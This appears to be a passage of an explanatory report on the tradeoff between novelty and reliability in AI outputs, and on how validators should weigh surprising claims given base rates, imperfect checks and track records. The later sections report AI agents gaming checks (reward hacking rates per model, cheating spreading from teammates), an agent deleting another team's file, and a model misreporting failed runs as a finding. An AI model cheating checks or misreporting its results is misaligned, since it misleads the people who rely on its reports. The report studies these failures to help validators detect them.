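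For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning uses an estimate by Alan Turing. If one in five of the birthday statements read so far is about somebody who appears nowhere else, then roughly one in five future statements will be about somebody new. The model can't work out a new person's birthday, and a random guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if the model gives dates as often as the training text does, it will be wrong about nearly all of these people.

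The exact theorem includes corrections for finite data:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The bound holds with probability at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples and at least 18.0% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much stronger.

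A language model that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" can avoid errors completely. The bound allows this because such a model no longer imitates the training text, so its δ is large. Models often keep guessing after further training, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way tests are graded. More importantly for discovery, the birthday result assumes that the right answers are random and independent of each other. A mathematical theorem follows from other statements, so a model may be able to prove one that never appeared in its training data.

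### Varshney's tradeoff between novelty and quality

Lav Varshney's *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) studies a tradeoff that doesn't depend on hallucination. Its theorems concern *combinatorial creativity*, which means combining familiar elements in new ways, as a cook does with ingredients. Varshney measures novelty by *Bayesian surprise*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of existing works and the distribution with the new work included. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013) applies this measure to recipes, starting from the dishes a particular person already knows.

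For example, adding an eleventh dish to a collection of 10 different, equally weighted dishes gives log₂(11/10), or about 0.14 bits of surprise, measured from the old distribution to the new one. Adding a new dish to a collection of 1,000 gives only about 0.0014 bits. This helps explain why the limit depends on the maturity of the field, since novelty is easier to achieve when people have tried few of the possibilities.

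The limit resembles the capacity–cost curve in information theory, which gives the most information that a communication channel can carry for a given average cost. Varshney's version gives the most novelty possible for a given average quality. Suppose a cook can make a familiar dish with quality 9 and novelty 1, or a strange one with quality 5 and novelty 4. To keep the average quality at 8 or above, the cook can make the strange dish at most a quarter of the time, so the average novelty can be at most 1.75. Accepting an average quality of 7 raises that maximum to 2.5.

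The theorem limits the best possible mixture. A cook who serves bad, familiar food can improve both quality and novelty, and so can one who discovers a dish with quality 9 and novelty 4. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a more capable system must give up quality to be more novel than a less capable one.

Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, apply the same reasoning to safety, arguing that a safety requirement makes creativity more difficult because it rules out some works. Removing options can't improve the best available mixture, but it may leave it unchanged. For example, a ban on poisonous mushrooms doesn't affect a cook's best dishes if they don't contain any. Varshney and Varshney also note that people are often more creative under constraints. They call this a computational phenomenon, whereas the theorem describes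 a statistical one in systems that are already optimal.

### What the theorems imply about scientific discovery

The theorems on breadth don't imply that an AI system must hallucinate more to make more discoveries. In the generation game, a string is new if the adversary hasn't shown it yet, even if everyone already knows it or nobody would care about it. A program could achieve great breadth in arithmetic by listing correct sums that nobody has written down. A program that produces only theorems about distances between points has very little breadth, but it could still disprove a famous conjecture.

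The program in the game also cannot check its outputs, whereas scientists can run experiments and mathematicians can check proofs. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a perfect proof checker, which accepts every statement in a large language F of valid statements. A smaller language H inside F contains the valuable statements. The program receives examples from only part of H, and that part represents the mathematical literature. Every new output is valuable (in H), trivial (in F but not H) or false (outside F).

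With the checker, a program can cover every unseen valuable statement without ever asserting a false one, by allowing itself to output anything the checker accepts. Without the checker, this is impossible for some collections. But the checker doesn't help the program distinguish valuable statements from trivial ones. Li and colleagues prove that the checker doesn't enlarge the class of collections for which a program can eventually produce all the unseen valuable statements and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues' negative examples do help with this, because they can include true but worthless statements.

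Trivial statements can look impressive. Li and colleagues wrote a short script that produced an equation involving the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, although its mathematical content was 1 + 1 = 2. A computer immediately verified that the equation was correct.

They also calculate how a program's coverage of the valuable statements depends on how many trivial ones it may output. Suppose the literature contains a share α of the valuable statements. For a family of languages that they construct, a program that outputs only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee a coverage of at most α/2, while one that may output infinitely many can reach 1 − α/2. If the literature contains 10% of the valuable statements, these figures are 5% and 95%. In the second case, trivial statements can still become arbitrarily rare as a share of the output. For example, it would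 be enough for their number to grow as the square root of the number of outputs, with 1,000 among the first million.

This works because density depends on what the program eventually outputs, however long that takes. The program slowly works through the possible statements alongside its more promising guesses, so it eventually reaches every valuable one. But if this search takes up only √N of the first N outputs, getting through a million statements requires a trillion outputs. A research group with a limited budget would need a way to guess which statements to try first, which a proof checker can't provide.

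## Experiments on creativity and reliability in language models

If a language model's creativity and its hallucinations have the same cause, methods that reduce hallucination should also make it less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* and expected this result. Instead, one method raised the kind of creativity they were most interested in, one lowered it and one had little effect.

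In *chain of verification*, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them and then revises. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and a provisional guess at the next word can be read from any of them. *Decoding by contrasting layers*, or DoLa, subtracts an earlier layer's scores from the last layer's, which favours words that only the later layers support. *Retrieval-augmented generation* searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues applied these methods to five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

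### How the benchmarks define creativity

The experiment used one benchmark for programming and one for stories. Both separate *convergent* creativity (solving a problem within its constraints) from *divergent* creativity (producing varied or unusual ideas).

The programming benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 contest problems, each with about 30 solutions by human programmers. It makes the problems harder by banning up to five techniques. The convergent score is the share of a model's programs that pass every test and use no banned technique. The divergent score is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions. For example, a program that uses four techniques, one of which no human used, scores 0.25.

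In the story benchmark, CS4, a model revises a story to satisfy up to 39 constraints. The convergent score is the story's coherence multiplied by the share of constraints it satisfies, so a story with a coherence of 0.8 that satisfies 30 of the 39 scores about 0.62. The divergent score is higher when the text repeats fewer phrases. It is the product of the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct.

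The two divergent scores measure novelty or variety, but not whether the output is useful. A program that crashes can get full marks if no human used its techniques, and a list of random words would score very well because it hardly repeats a phrase.

The table gives the changes in divergent creativity, relative to the same model without the method:

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
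| Chain of verification | up to +12.5% for the smallest model, +2% to +4% for two mid-sized ones, −3% to +2% for another | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

These effects are small. A 5% increase could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.21, and convergent creativity hardly changed. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that verification questions lead a model to consider alternatives instead of committing to its first draft. If so, checking an answer can make it more original as well as more reliable.

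The retrieval result may reflect the documents more than the method. The problems were contest puzzles written as short stories, while the collection was mostly tutorials, code and software documentation, so many of the retrieved passages were probably of little use.

DoLa's effect may also be specific to its method. Banerjee and colleagues found that activity in a model's early layers best predicted whether it would write an unusual program, and those are the layers DoLa subtracts. When they instead amplified the five layers most associated with divergent creativity and suppressed the five least associated with it, divergent scores rose and convergent scores did not fall.

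Banerjee and colleagues found that each method of reducing hallucination affected creativity similarly across models, but that different methods had opposite effects. They conclude from the similarity across models that the relationship between creativity and hallucination is inherent in language models. However, the differences between methods are good evidence that reducing hallucination need not reduce divergent creativity. The results don't show how much creativity changes for a given reduction in hallucination, because they compare creativity scores and not how many hallucinations each method removed.

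### Sampling temperature

Some researchers think the tradeoff is unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write that the mechanisms behind creative generation "necessarily increase hallucination risk". Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. If a model gives word i the probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

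pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives three possible words probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 96%, 3% and less than 1%, and at a temperature of 2 they become about 59%, 26% and 15%. If only the first word is correct, increasing the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the error rate from 20% to about 41%. If all three are good ways to begin a story, the same increase adds variety without adding errors.

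Temperature therefore does create a tradeoff when a question has one right answer and the model already gives that answer the highest probability. But temperature never changes which word is most likely, and it isn't the only source of novelty. The model's most likely answer can itself be new to users, and lowering the temperature then makes the model more likely to give it.

### Original answers and useful answers

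*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a tradeoff. The researchers asked six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a paperclip, and recruited people to rate the answers. The correlation between originality and usefulness ratings was −0.49, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between surprise and usefulness was −0.64.

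A correlation of −0.49 allows many exceptions, since differences in originality account for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness (0.49² ≈ 0.24). It also describes only the answers that models gave, not all possible answers. If equal numbers of ideas are original and useful, original only, useful only, and neither, then originality and usefulness are unrelated. But if a model leaves out the ideas that are neither, the correlation among the rest is −0.5. Such selection might not explain the ratings, but it could produce a correlation of about the same size without any underlying conflict between originality and usefulness.

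Schapiro and colleagues then altered each model by enlarging parameters that mattered a lot for creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", but not for others, such as "Be precise". Ratings of originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and ratings of surprise by 0.43, but usefulness fell. One altered model proposed turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood, which raters found very original but not very useful.

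A loss of usefulness could mean that the models had just moved along a fixed tradeoff between usefulness and novelty. To test this, Schapiro and colleagues scored the best combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness that the models achieved. The altered models scored 15.2% higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The alterations also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an average of 3.13 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the parameters that mattered for MMLU questions unchanged, but accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. They infer that the same parameters support both divergent thinking and factual knowledge, though they accept that this might be an artefact of how they identified the parameters. Even if they are right about these models, different training might separate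 the two abilities.

### What training does to variety and accuracy

*Post-training* teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Schapiro and colleagues describe mode collapse as a known problem in post-trained models, and they found a lot of it in their own tests. When they asked models for ten nouns as different from each other as possible, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three families of models. A single list might look original, but anyone who had seen a few others could guess much of it.

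The alterations reduced the share of the ten favourite words by 10.2 points, so the models could produce more variety than they usually did. All six models had already had post-training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether post-training caused the narrowness. Testing that would require comparing them with the same models before post-training.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, did compare different ways of training the same model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters:

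| What the training rewarded | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers to questions with hallucinations | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% |
| Average of both | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% |

Training for faithfulness alone made the writing worse, and training for writing alone more than tripled the hallucinations in summaries. HARPO improved both writing and faithfulness. It rewards good writing only when a second model, acting as judge, finds no hallucination in the answer, so an answer with an invented detail can still earn that reward if the judge misses it. The training also begins with about 95% creative tasks and gradually reduces them to 5%. When Yu and colleagues reversed the order, the writing score rose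 to 34.30%, but 9.64% of summaries contained hallucinations.

HARPO improved both measures in all five models tested. This doesn't contradict Varshney's theorem on novelty and quality, because the theorem limits only systems that are already as good as they can be, and the original models clearly were not.

Some of the improvement in faithfulness may be illusory, because the judge that gave the rewards also measured the final hallucination rates. On a human-labeled test set, this judge caught only about 72% of the answers that contained hallucinations, so a model could have learned to make the kinds of errors that the judge misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

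A more basic limitation is that the experiments measured hallucination in summaries and answers to questions, but creativity in separate writing tasks. A model can do well on both by summarizing accurately and writing inventive stories, but discovery requires a single output to be both new and true. The definition of hallucination also doesn't suit discovery, because it covers any statement that the source document doesn't support, including a true one that the model inferred.

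### Research ideas before and after a test

People often have to judge the novelty and usefulness of a research idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier experiment, experts rated an AI system's ideas as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work than human researchers' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) investigated what happened when people carried out the ideas.

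Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen, without being told where the idea came from. The AI system had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing which ideas came from the AI system.

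The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

| Rating | AI ideas: before → after | Change | Human ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

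The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four ratings, losing their lead and finishing lower on each. But with only 43 projects, the final differences in average scores were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers had followed the ideas. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, which made the results less convincing. Even without those six projects, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further.

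The more likely explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results. Some wrote that they liked an idea on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. When reviewers saw the actual results, they could notice that a method barely improved on a simple prompt, cost too much to run or had beaten only weak alternatives.

Scores before execution were mostly poor guides to scores afterwards. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution were even moderately negatively correlated, so a validator who funded only the most exciting AI proposals might have done no better than by choosing at random. The AI ideas also lost a point for novelty, even though their methods had not changed. Reviewers may have found the ideas less distinctive in a full paper, or may have initially given credit for novelty partly because they expected the ideas to work.

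The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now far behind the best ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current systems. Reviewers would probably still have the same difficulty, though, because it comes from judging ideas without results. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), Li and Chen compared 26 research ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge given only the text preferred the untested version in 10 of the 26 pairs, and giving the judge access to other papers did not prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have been better ideas, but nobody could have known that from the text.

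### Frontier models on research tasks

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work, using the standards it applies to its staff. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Si and colleagues found a similar weakness in much older models.

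An experimental error can look like a discovery. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have found it novel and plausible.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if a model is meant to select its own best ideas.

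In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which models had to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent human-developed technique they had never seen. The score depends on those gains rather than on anyone's opinion of novelty, so a strange but useless technique would score nothing. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. So far, the test uses only one human technique for comparison.

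These results don't mean that frontier models can't produce important new ideas, since an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in the same year. They also aren't evidence of a tradeoff, because a model that reuses old ideas and misreads its own experiments lacks both novelty and reliability.

### A real tradeoff, a training artefact or a flaw in scoring

Flaws in scoring can make a tradeoff appear where there is none. If a model writes many broken programs that use strange techniques, a method that stopped it from writing them would lower its divergent score on NeoCoder, even though the programs had no value. Usefulness ratings of untested ideas have a related problem, because people may rate unfamiliar ideas lower just because they find it harder to picture them working.

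If the tradeoff is an artefact of training, it should shrink when developers change what they reward. This happened with Qwen3-4B. Rewarding only faithfulness made its writing worse, but a different reward improved both its writing and its faithfulness.

A tradeoff is real only if it would remain even after the best possible training. Qwen3-4B shows signs of one, since no version combined the highest writing score with a low hallucination rate. But five versions of a small model can't show its limits, and those limits can move as models improve. After the same HARPO training, the larger Qwen3-8B scored 41.43% on writing, close to the 43.35% that Qwen3-4B reached when Yu and colleagues rewarded only writing. Yet 1.56% of the larger model's summaries contained hallucinations, compared with 24.31% for that version of Qwen3-4B.

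To find out whether discovery involves a real tradeoff, researchers would have to test outputs and then score each one for both novelty and validity. The reviews that Si and colleagues collected come closest. For finished projects, the overall score correlated strongly with every other rating, including novelty and effectiveness, so novelty did not seem to count against a project. But each reviewer gave all the ratings for a project, so a good general impression may have raised them all.

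## What a passed check or a good record proves about an unlikely claim

If an output was unlikely to be valid before testing, passing an imperfect test may not make it likely to be valid. Suppose a system makes 10,000 claims, of which 1% are true, and a validator's check accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The check accepts 95 of the 100 true claims and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 95 of the 590 accepted claims, or 16%, are true.

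This calculation uses three rates. The *base rate*, b, is the share of claims of a given kind that are true before anyone checks them. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of true claims that the check accepts, and the *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of false claims that it accepts. The probability that an accepted claim is true is the share of true acceptances among all acceptances:

P(true | accepted) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

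With the same check, the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by d/f, which here is 19. Even odds become 19 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. To be 95% confident in a claim with a 1% base rate, a validator needs a check that multiplies the odds by 1,881. If the check still accepts 95% of true claims, it can accept only about 0.05% of false ones, or one in 2,000. Accepting every true claim, with no change in the share of false ones accepted, would raise the 16% only to 17%.

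If false claims that pass one check are no more likely than other false claims to pass the next, a second check of the same quality raises the probability that the claim is true from 16% to 78%, and a third raises it to 99%. Checks that share a weakness add less. A check that accepts false claims as often as true ones adds nothing, and reviewers' opinions of untested research ideas may be almost as uninformative.

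### Hume, Price and the lottery

These calculations seem to imply that nobody should believe a very surprising report from a source that is sometimes wrong. Philosophers have argued about this since 1748, when David Hume published an essay on miracles. Hume's maxim is that testimony can't establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. In *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, Earman (1993) tries to express this in terms of probability. Richard Price, the minister who arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, took Hume's maxim to mean that people should reject a report whenever the event is less likely than an error by the witness.

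Price thought this rule was absurd, and Earman reprints his reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Each event is much less likely than an error by the newspaper, so under the rule readers should reject all nine reports. But given the newspaper's accuracy, about six of them are true.

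The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later worked out a similar case in detail. Someone draws one ticket from 1,000, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that it was number 79. This could happen in two ways:

- The ticket was 79 and the witness reported it correctly. The probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000.
- The ticket was another number, the witness got it wrong, and the wrong number happened to be 79. The probability is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000.

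The report is therefore 90% likely to be true, although the chance of drawing 79 was only 0.1%. It would still be 90% likely to be true if there were a million tickets.

Laplace then replaced the tickets with 999 black balls and one white ball. The same witness reports a white ball, which again had a 0.1% chance of being drawn. But now a witness who is wrong about a black ball can only call it white, so the probability of a false report is 999/1,000 × 1/10, or 999 in 10,000. The report is only 0.9% likely to be true. Earman concludes that Price was wrong to think that the probability of a reported event always matches the reliability of the honest witness who reports it.

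How much a report proves depends on how often the source would give that particular answer if it were false. This happens about 0.01% of the time in the lottery, because the errors are spread over 999 wrong numbers, compared with 10% of the time with the balls. A motive can also make a particular false answer more likely. If the witness has bet on 79, and so names it in one out of every nine false reports, the probability that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%.

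Errors make a report less trustworthy when they keep landing on the same answer whatever the truth is. Errors that cluster around the truth don't have this effect. Earman points out that a newspaper that misprints a winning lottery number will probably swap two digits or get one wrong. Its errors then fall close to the true number, but over many lotteries they don't favour any one number, so readers can trust a report of 79 as much as before.

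Hume was partly right, since enough black balls would make any fallible witness's report of a white one unbelievable. But however many black balls there are, a sufficiently reliable witness would make the report credible. If there are 999 and the witness is wrong once in 100,000 times, the report is 99% likely to be true. In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican (2013) calls Earman's treatment of Hume "abusive and merciless", but Laplace's arithmetic doesn't depend on what Hume meant.

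### Which surprising AI outputs this supports

The lottery argument supports a surprising AI output when there are many possible wrong answers and the system has no tendency to give this particular one by mistake. Suppose someone asks how many ways there are to cover a large board with dominoes, and a system that is right nine times in ten on such questions returns a 12-digit number. Nobody would have guessed that number, but it is about 90% likely to be right. If another system with unrelated errors returns the same number, the number is almost certainly right, because two random errors would hardly ever agree on all 12 digits.

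The argument doesn't help much with yes-or-no questions, which are like the black and white balls. If one in 100 candidate drugs works, and a system correctly classifies 90% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't, a drug it classifies as working has only about an 8% chance of working. A bare claim that a famous conjecture is false has the same problem, whereas a proof gives the validator something more specific to check.

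The argument also fails when there are many possible answers but the system's errors favour an attractive one, such as a common misconception or the result its users hope for. Price recognised this problem, writing that people would immediately believe that ticket 1500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate if told it was ticket 1. Both are equally likely, but the coincidence of ticket 1 being drawn first tempts people to make up a story.

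Price also imagined someone who claims to have heard their own age, the day of the month and the year drawn one after another. Listeners would scarcely believe it. But if the person reported only the numbers, and listeners noticed the coincidence themselves, they would have no special reason for doubt. A validator can apply this by hiding from the system which answer would be attractive. For example, a system that analyses a drug trial could receive the data for groups A and B without learning which group took the drug. This only works if the system can't tell from the data.

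One unlikely report can be credible when a series of them is not. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses a man called Henry who tells several stories about unrelated, improbable events. Each story is evidence for only one event, but all of them are evidence that Henry is a liar. Suppose 99% of AI systems are honest and announce a breakthrough on 1% of the problems they get, while the other 1% invent results and announce a breakthrough half the time. A system that announces a breakthrough on its first problem is 66% likely to be honest. If it announces another on its second problem, that probability falls to 4%. But a much more capable honest system would also announce two breakthroughs, so a validator who thinks such a system might exist should test the results instead of dismissing them.

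### Selection against the check

A check that works well on single answers can fail when a system makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes. Suppose a system always solves 20 of 100 hard problems and never solves the other 80. The validator again uses a check that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the system answers each problem once, the validator accepts 19 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right.

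Now suppose the system tries each problem up to 50 times, stopping when an answer passes. It gets a right answer accepted on all 20 problems it can solve. For each of the others, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so it also gets wrong answers accepted on about 74 of them. Only 21% of the accepted answers are now right. The check judges each answer as accurately as before, but the system now has up to 50 chances to get a wrong answer past it on each problem it can't solve.

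This example assumes that the check's errors on different attempts are independent. If it rejects every wrong answer to a problem for the same reason, retrying does less harm. A validator can apply a new check to the accepted answers. A new check of the same quality would accept 19 of the 20 right answers and about 4 of the 74 wrong ones, bringing the share of right answers back to about 84%. If the system can retry against the new check, the problem will return.

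Some checks give scores, and users keep the candidate with the highest one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse this for scores and true quality that follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. If both are measured in standard deviations above average, then

expected true quality of the winner = ρ × expected score of the winner

If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of about 2.5 but an average true quality of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, these averages are about 3.2 and 1.6. A larger search therefore finds better candidates, but their scores also overstate their quality by more.

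Real checks can do worse than this if bad candidates have features that raise their scores. Reddy and Karmakar tested this with tiny computer programs made from six operations. When they chose among 2,048 candidates by running them, the winner passed 83% of its test cases on average. They also used a statistical model that scored programs by their length and the operations they contained, without running them. The top-scoring program got better as the number of candidates rose to about 512, but with 2,048 it passed only 10% of its test cases, barely more than the 8% for a program chosen at random.

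They expected the same decline in a larger experiment with a richer set of programs, but it didn't happen. The weak scoring model's choices stopped improving but didn't get significantly worse, and a stronger model's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. So a large search doesn't always make the result worse, though with both models it achieved a shrinking fraction of what a perfect check would have.

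Language models that judge code without running it have a milder version of this problem. On one set of programming problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved 83.5% of what a perfect judge would have achieved when choosing between two candidates, but 72.9% when choosing among 32. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

None of this requires a system trying to deceive anyone. On 13% of the problems that Reddy and Karmakar counted as informative, at least one of 32 ordinary attempts got a score of 0.8 or higher out of 1 from Haiku but passed at most a fifth of its tests. When they instead asked a model to write subtly wrong code, most of the code was correct.

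### Systems that cheat

An AI agent can also find a way to pass a check without properly doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents running 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

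The last column of the table shows how much such differences could matter to a validator. Its figures are for a hypothetical case in which half of a model's honest outputs are valid, the check accepts 95% of valid outputs and 5% of honest but invalid ones, and every cheat passes.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Share of accepted outputs that would be valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 93% |
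| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 65% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 22% |

The same check could therefore be adequate for one model and nearly useless for another. The last column is only an illustration, because not every cheat in the test was an attempt to fool a check. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The measured rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Any test can also miss some cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own evaluations as lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook some cases.

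### What a good record proves

People often trust a system because it has been right before. If a system makes errors at a rate p, the chance that n outputs in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct outputs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at higher error rates it is smaller. So after 300 outputs without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. After n outputs without an error, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/n.

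This limit may still be too high. To show that a check wrongly accepts at most 0.05% of false claims, a validator would have to test it on about 6,000 false claims and find that it accepts none. The record also includes only errors that somebody noticed. If reviewers notice half of all errors, 300 outputs with no known errors show only that the error rate is at most about 2%.

Bayes's own approach, as Earman describes it, starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. After n correct outputs, the probability that the next one will be correct is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.7% after 300. But the probability that the next 300 will all be correct is only about 50%. Price made a similar point about a die that has landed on the same face a million times. That record is a good reason to expect the same face on the next throw, but not on every future throw.

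All these calculations assume that future outputs will be of the same kind as past ones. Suppose 294 of the 300 outputs were routine and only six were surprising. If the two kinds have different error rates, only those six are evidence about how often surprising outputs are wrong. Even if all six were correct, they show only that this rate is at most about 39%. A surprising output is also harder to check, so its errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

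It isn't always obvious which past cases are of the same kind. Earman discusses this problem for witnesses to miracles. Religious enthusiasts may often be deceived, but those determined to expose false miracles may be deceived much less often. Similarly, a validator could judge an AI system's new theorem by the system's record on all questions, on mathematics, or on open problems. The narrower records are more relevant but contain fewer cases. It helps to keep a separate record of surprising outputs and how they turned out.

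A good record can also mislead when working conditions change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested more than 20,000 agents using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, and so would have had good records, cheated most of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat. If that cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with no examples from teammates, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one.

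### Brilliant moves and blunders in Go

Go is a good test of how far a record can support a surprising output. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, was so unusual that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, or about 13 bits of surprise. AlphaGo won, and the move became famous as an example of machine creativity.

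Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant 78th move. AlphaGo responded with a mistake, followed it with several strange moves and lost. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it made the mistake, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. Spectators had similar evidence in both games, because they saw a system with an excellent record play moves that no expert would have chosen.

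A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on unusual moves. Suppose a program makes 10,000 moves, of which 9,900 look normal and include 10 errors, while 100 look strange and include 40. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, but 40% of its strange moves are errors. A spectator who applied the overall rate to a strange move would trust it far too much, but rejecting every strange move would mean rejecting 60 good ones.

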